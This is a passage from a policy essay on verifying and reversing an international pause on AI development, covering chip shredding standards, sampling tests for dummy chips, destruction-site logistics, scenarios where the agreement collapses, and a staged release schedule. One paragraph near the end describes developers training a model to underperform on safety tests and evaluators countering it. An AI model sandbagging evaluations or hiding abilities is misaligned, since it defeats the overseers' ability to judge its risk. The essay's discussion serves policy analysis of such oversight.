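Existing standards for destroying electronic media were written to protect data, but they can also help with shredding chips. The American standards agency NIST distinguishes between clearing a device, purging it so that even a laboratory cannot recover the data, and destroying it. The National Security Agency requires solid-state drives that held classified data to be reduced to particles of about 2 millimetres. The international standard ISO/IEC 21964 has seven levels for electronic media, the strictest of which allows fragments of no more than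 half a square millimetre.

Much larger fragments would be enough to stop a processor from working. One crack through the silicon normally ruins it, and nobody can rejoin its billions of connections. The fourth level of the ISO standard limits fragments to 30 square millimetres. Shredding to that size would break an H100's 814-square-millimetre processor into nearly 30 pieces. It would also break up the memory stacks, which each cover roughly 100 square millimetres. Finer shredding would mainly protect the manufacturer's secrets.

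### How many chips to test

If a share d of the chips in a batch are dummies, the chance that n random tests catch at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

As with the serial-number checks in a census, testing 300 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of catching a batch in which 1% are dummies. For a daily batch of 10,000 chips, this would take 50 hours at ten minutes per test if inspectors tested one chip at a time, but they could finish within a shift by testing many at once.

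Inspectors would have to pick the chips individually. Testing 38 complete servers, which contain about 300 chips, would be more convenient, but a cheater could put all 100 dummies in 13 of the batch's 1,250 servers. The chance of finding a dummy would then fall from 95% to about a third.

A standard of 1% is stricter than it sounds when chips are inspected in batches. To replace 1% of 20 million chips with dummies, a cheat would have to get 200,000 dummies past the inspectors over many batches, and the chance of success shrinks with each batch. Over a whole programme, that chance depends on the total number of dummies and the share of chips that inspectors test.

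Testing one chip in 1,000 would take only 20,000 tests for the entire stock. A government that submitted 3,000 dummies would still have a 95% chance of being caught, however it spread them across the batches. If it submitted 40,000, it would almost certainly be caught. The parties would therefore need fewer than 300 tests a day once the programme was running smoothly, though they might want that many at first to build trust. These figures assume that the test detects every dummy and that nobody can swap chips after testing.

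### How long the work would take

One site that destroyed 10,000 chips a day would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to destroy 20 million. Ten such sites would take 200 days. Each site would have to destroy a chip about every nine seconds, around the clock.

Handling would probably limit the pace more than shredding, as it did with the B-52s. If workers spent ten minutes on each chip, 10,000 chips would take about 1,670 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for some 210 people. Each side would need about 30 inspectors to staff six posts at the site around the clock. Ten such sites would need about 2,100 workers, plus 300 inspectors from each side, which is a large but manageable number of people.

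A gradual phase-out would need fewer sites. If algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, governments would have to retire 6.7 million H100-equivalents in the first year, or about 18,000 a day. Two sites could handle that many even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100. At threefold growth, governments would need four sites.

Starting with the most powerful chips would remove computing power much faster. The 2.5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 table amount to more than 6 million H100-equivalents, and a single site could destroy them in 250 days. Owners would resist losing their newest chips first, because those are also the cheapest to run. One compromise could be to destroy chips from hidden sites first. Koopmanschap and Barten say that governments should monitor or dismantle any such chips they find, and destruction seems safer if the owner hid them deliberately.

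Chips waiting for the shredder are still usable, so a destruction site should never hold more than 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. A site could destroy that many H100s in four days, or the equivalent number of Blackwells in less than two. Chips beyond the limit could stay under seal at their data centers so that a long queue doesn't build up in one place.

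### Reusing memory, boards and other parts

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans salvaging or reselling parts from destroyed AI chips unless the coordinating body allows it. This is stricter than START's rules for bombers, which let owners remove the engines before destroying an aircraft. The Air Force also kept other reusable parts of its B-52s.

A strict rule makes sense for the memory, because a factory that could detach the stacks undamaged might use them in new AI chips. An H100 with 80 gigabytes has five working stacks, so a million H100s contain 5 million. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that suppliers had shipped memory to China in packages with weak solder, apparently so that buyers could remove it easily. Recovering stacks from a finished H100 would be much harder, but the shortage of this memory would give some buyers a reason to try.

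Boards and high-speed switches are also dangerous to release, because during a halt to chip production they could keep hidden chips running or replace links that inspectors had removed. Workers should destroy these parts too, or hand them to inspectors for use in repairs at declared sites. The register would have to list separately any that stayed in use.

Ordinary processors, standard memory, power supplies and empty cabinets are less of a concern, because buyers can easily get them elsewhere. Letting owners sell them would reduce waste and slightly lower the cost of a buyback. Smelters could also recover copper and gold from the shredded boards.

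## What happens to the remaining chips when a pause ends or breaks down

Most plans for a pause leave many chips intact. If the parties agree to end the pause, they can release those chips gradually and check the results as they go. If the agreement collapses, each government will use whatever chips it can access.

A collapse is a serious possibility. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a co-author of Plan A reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years, and puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement at only about 20%. If the risk of a breakdown is the same every year, the 50% estimate implies a 13% chance over two years and 29% over five. These numbers are guesses, but arms control agreements often fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START was suspended in 2023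 and expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

### Comparing four policies after five years

Suppose a pause lasts five years, nobody makes new training-capable chips, and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year. By the end, each chip can do 7.6 times (1.5⁵) as much as at the start. The table shows the effective compute that 20 million H100-equivalents would leave under four policies, ignoring wear. The last column shows the result if efficiency tripled every year instead.

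| Policy | Training-capable chips left | Effective compute (start = 1) | If efficiency tripled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every chip | 20 million | 7.6 | 243 |
| Retire a third each year | 2.6 million | 1.0 | 32 |
| Destroy 90% at the start | 2 million | 0.76 | 24 |
| Replace the stock with inference-only chips | 200,000 | 0.08 | 2.4 |

If governments kept every chip, even if some were sealed or in storage, a data center with a million connected H100s could match Grok 4's training run in two days, down from 15 days at the start of the pause.

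Retiring a third of the chips each year and destroying 90% at the start leave similar numbers after five years, but the early cut leaves much less compute if the agreement collapses sooner. After two years, effective compute would be 1.0 with yearly retirement and 0.23 with the early cut. The early cut would keep its advantage for about five and a half years, but users would lose most of their AI services before factories could make inference-only chips to replace the old ones.

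For the last policy, the hardwired pause, the table assumes that 1% of the old chips survive, in shared research sites and hidden places. The stock falls that low only once the replacement is complete. If a new inference chip took two years to design and the agreement collapsed at the end of that time, nearly all the old chips would still be in service, and effective compute would be 2.25 times its starting level.

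None of these policies is enough if efficiency triples every year. Even the hardwired pause would then end with more effective compute than it began with, so a fixed schedule of cuts is risky unless governments can speed it up.

### What each side could use after a collapse

If a pause collapsed, a government could restart connected chips in its own data centers within days, whereas restarting stored chips might take weeks or months. An agreement could delay a restart somewhat by requiring governments to give notice before leaving. The United States gave six months' notice when it left the INF Treaty in 2019. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and in January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. A notice period helps only if the departing government observes it or cannot reach its chips in the meantime.

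Plan A relies on destroying chips if the deal fails. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the idea as presented by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Each side might also hold kill switches for the other's chips. Both would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips in cold storage.

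Forethought, a research organisation, doubts in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this would work. It argues that a violation might go undetected for several days, and that the violator might defend its data centers or copy its model weights elsewhere before the data centers are destroyed. It worries most that the other government might not carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers only by accepting the loss of its own. The United States would still have its new methods and weights, so China might decide to race instead.

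Plan A makes this problem worse because it lets the number of chips keep growing. Forethought calculates that computing capacity would be about 100 times larger by 2033. It applies the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, research that would otherwise take a year to produce superintelligence would take about two weeks with 100 times as much computing.

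By the same rule, destroying 90% of the chips would extend that year to five years. The rule is only a rough estimate, and better methods would shorten the time again. But if governments destroy chips years in advance, this gives protection without requiring anyone to make a hard decision during a crisis.

A reserve could still be useful if most of its chips could not train models. The Plan A co-author suggests adding large numbers of chips with safer models built into their circuits. Hospitals and businesses would then keep their AI services if the pause collapsed, and governments would have one less reason to restart the old data centers.

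### Iran's centrifuges and the Arak reactor

The Iran nuclear deal used both reversible and irreversible measures, and its collapse tested both. Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage, including roughly 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m type. It also had an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. In January 2016, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled the vessel's openings with concrete, and the IAEA verified that it was unusable.

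The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for another year and began exceeding them in July 2019. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal had let it keep about 1,000 centrifuges but not enrich uranium. In late 2020 it began enriching with IR-2m centrifuges underground at Natanz, and by the end of 2021 it was running about as many there as it had once put into storage.

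In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days. It would have taken a year when the United States left the deal. The stored centrifuges explain only part of this change, because Iran had also built newer models and enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

The Arak reactor had never operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran disabled its core with concrete. The concrete may not be what stopped Iran from finishing the reactor, because the deal also promised Iran help with a redesigned reactor that would produce much less plutonium, and the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was not building the original design.

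In January 2019, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like the ones it had filled with concrete. An owner of AI chips could get around their destruction in the same way, by buying replacements beforehand and hiding them.

The uranium that Iran shipped to Russia may be the closest parallel to destroyed chips. Iran could not take it back, but it still had centrifuges to make more. By May 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 9,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, close to the amount it had before the deal. The shipment kept Iran's stockpile smaller for several years, but only because Iran enriched slowly at first.

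A government that abandoned an AI pause could move much faster than Iran did. With the growth assumed above, a stored chip could do 7.6 times as much training after five years, whereas a centrifuge gains nothing in storage. Chips are also mass-produced and interchangeable, so spares are much easier to find than parts for a unique reactor. And the collapse of a pause would free both the United States and China to race, whereas the nuclear deal limited only Iran's programme.

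### How long replacing the chips would take

Destroying chips delays a government only until factories replace them. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, factories delivered about 32 million H100-equivalents that year. The table compares that rate with Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and with a possible cap of a million a year. The last column covers the 18 million chips that would be lost if governments destroyed 90% of the stock.

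| Factory output | H100-equivalents a year | Time to make 100,000 | Time to make 18 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factories, at 2026 growth | 32 million | 1 day | 7 months |
| Broadcom's TPUs alone | 8 million | 5 days | 27 months |
| Capped production | 1 million | 5 weeks | 18 years |

These times apply only once factories are delivering finished chips. Making an advanced chip takes several months from blank wafer to working server, so a factory that had stopped would need at least that long to deliver its first batch. Even so, if the factories stayed ready, governments could replace 90% of the stock in about a year.

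Rebuilding would take longer if the parties had also dismantled production lines. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the environmental cost of AI video, reports that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to processors, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Governments could therefore close most of these memory and packaging lines while leaving the factories that make processors for phones and computers largely alone.

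New packaging and memory plants take years to build, and a full chip factory can take longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today.

Inference-only chips could make it easier to close the production lines for high-bandwidth memory, because designs like Taalas's HC1 do not need it. But chips for larger models may still need advanced packaging. If so, a pause that relied on hardwired chips would preserve part of the industry that a government needs to make training chips again.

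The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. It would also require the council's unanimous approval for transfers of chipmaking equipment, partly because a country could join the agreement, build up its factories and then leave. But if the agreement collapsed, working factories could exceed the cap the next day.

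### A release schedule for an agreed end

To end the pause by agreement, the parties must decide when AI development is safe enough to resume. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions. One is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, has had years of successful results. Others include broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored development project.

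Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a common limit on AI capabilities at the same rate and time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks decision procedures, and that it explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing and threaten to destroy it, but not how they would settle disagreements about the next step.

A workable schedule could release chips in small batches while gradually raising the limit on the size of a training run. Restoring the old limits at once would be a mistake because training methods may have improved during the pause. If training became 1.5 times more efficient each year, then after five years a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would be equivalent to a run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of the pause. The illustrative schedule below therefore starts with a smaller limit and triples it at each step.

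| Step | Chips for training, per party | Limit on one run | Equivalent run at the start of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2 | 30,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3 | 90,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 4 | 270,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

At each step, the released chips would need about six months to complete a training run at the limit. A party that used them to train at the next limit early would need 19 months. If testing added six months to each step, the four steps would take about four years. All other training-capable chips would stay under the rules of the pause.

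The parties would move to the next step only after meeting four conditions:

- evaluators from both sides have tested the new models and found no dangerous abilities or attempts to hide them;
- inspectors can account for all the released chips and what they ran;
- safety researchers have shown that their methods work on models at the current level;
- both sides have successfully tested a sudden shutdown.

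Developers might train a model to perform badly on tests so that they could move on sooner. In How to pace the US frontier, the AI Futures Project suggests that evaluators could counter this by training the model further on the tested tasks to reveal hidden abilities. Evaluators would need access to models that companies use only internally, as well as those they sell.

The AI Futures Project also proposes that governments cap the risk posed by each company's work, as estimated by independent assessors with the same access as employees. Its example is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, or 38% over a four-year schedule. The project calls this cap enormously high, and chose it for a situation in which the United States was still racing China. Parties that had just ended a pause together should be able to accept a far lower one.

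Better methods would raise effective compute even if the parties stayed at the same step. If research resumed and efficiency tripled in a year, the chips and FLOP limit of step 1 would allow the same capability as step 2. The parties would have to lower the FLOP limit as methods improved, or count the improvement as part of the next step.

Forethought would let methods improve first and add chips later, because governments can add chips fairly easily but would struggle to remove them. The Plan A co-author prefers to add chips first, because better methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. More computing also lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Forethought says it isn't sure which order is safer. Adding chips in small batches seems better at the start, because it leaves both options open.

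The power to halt a release matters as much as its schedule. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency cut in the FLOP limits would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could end the cut by withholding approval. Reversing this rule would be safer during a release. Any party could then return everyone to the previous step, and training could resume only if both countries agreed. The drawback is that a government could use the halt to delay a rival's progress.

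### The risk that one party rushes ahead

Each party might fear that the other will use the first released chips to race ahead. Under the schedule above, other governments would have up to 19 months to respond if a violator used only its released batch, but much less if it also seized the chips still running inference. Slow links and a small remaining stock would limit that danger.

Mint argues that the parties are in a repeated game, in which a government may lose more from the end of cooperation than it gains by cheating once. This is persuasive when the gain from cheating is modest, but less so if a government believes that a short lead would give it lasting superiority, because it would then have little reason to care about future cooperation. None of the proposals fully addresses this danger.

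### Pressure from owners

Owners would push for an early release because waiting costs them money. At the yearly rent of $14,000 per chip used earlier, owners would lose about $36 billion a year if 2.6 million H100-equivalents sat idle. They would lose less if the chips could still run approved models.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to declare their systems safe, and says it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips. Companies with far more at stake in a release would presumably lobby even harder.

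Buying the chips outright would remove much of this pressure, since former owners would gain nothing from an early restart. The parties could also pay assessors from a common fund and ban them from working for AI companies for several years afterwards. But even after a buyback, governments may want to restart the chips themselves for military or economic reasons.

### Unequal positions at the end

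How the parties divide the cuts would decide who leads when the pause ends. The United States had more than 12 times as much computing capacity as China at the end of 2025, counting only recorded chips. If both retired a third of their chips each year, after five years the United States would have 1.8 million H100-equivalents and China about 150,000. If both instead had to cut to the same number, the American lead in chips would disappear.

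Washington and Beijing would see these choices very differently. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it gains when others slow down. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would find it hard to accept a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

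New chip production could make the difference larger. At the 2026 production rate, companies supplying the United States could replace 90% of its chips in about five months. If China could make 700,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly as many as Huawei had made in total by autumn 2025, it would need 17 months to do the same. But most of the American supply comes from Taiwan, and a war or blockade could cut it off.

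If the deal failed, Plan A would return both sides to roughly their old positions. According to Forethought, the United States would have 80% of the computing in cold storage and China 8%, whereas by 2040 they would have 35% and 20% of the computing in use. This might reassure Washington. It would also give China a strong reason not to destroy American data centers, since China would lose much of its relative strength if it did.

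The Washington Naval Treaty shows that rivals can agree on unequal limits, at least for a time. For every five tons of battleships that Britain and the United States could each keep, Japan could keep three. Japan accepted this in 1922, but many of its naval officers resented it. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and the limits ended two years later. An unequal limit on AI chips might also last long enough for a five- or ten-year pause, but no published proposal sets a ratio that both the United States and China seem likely to accept.
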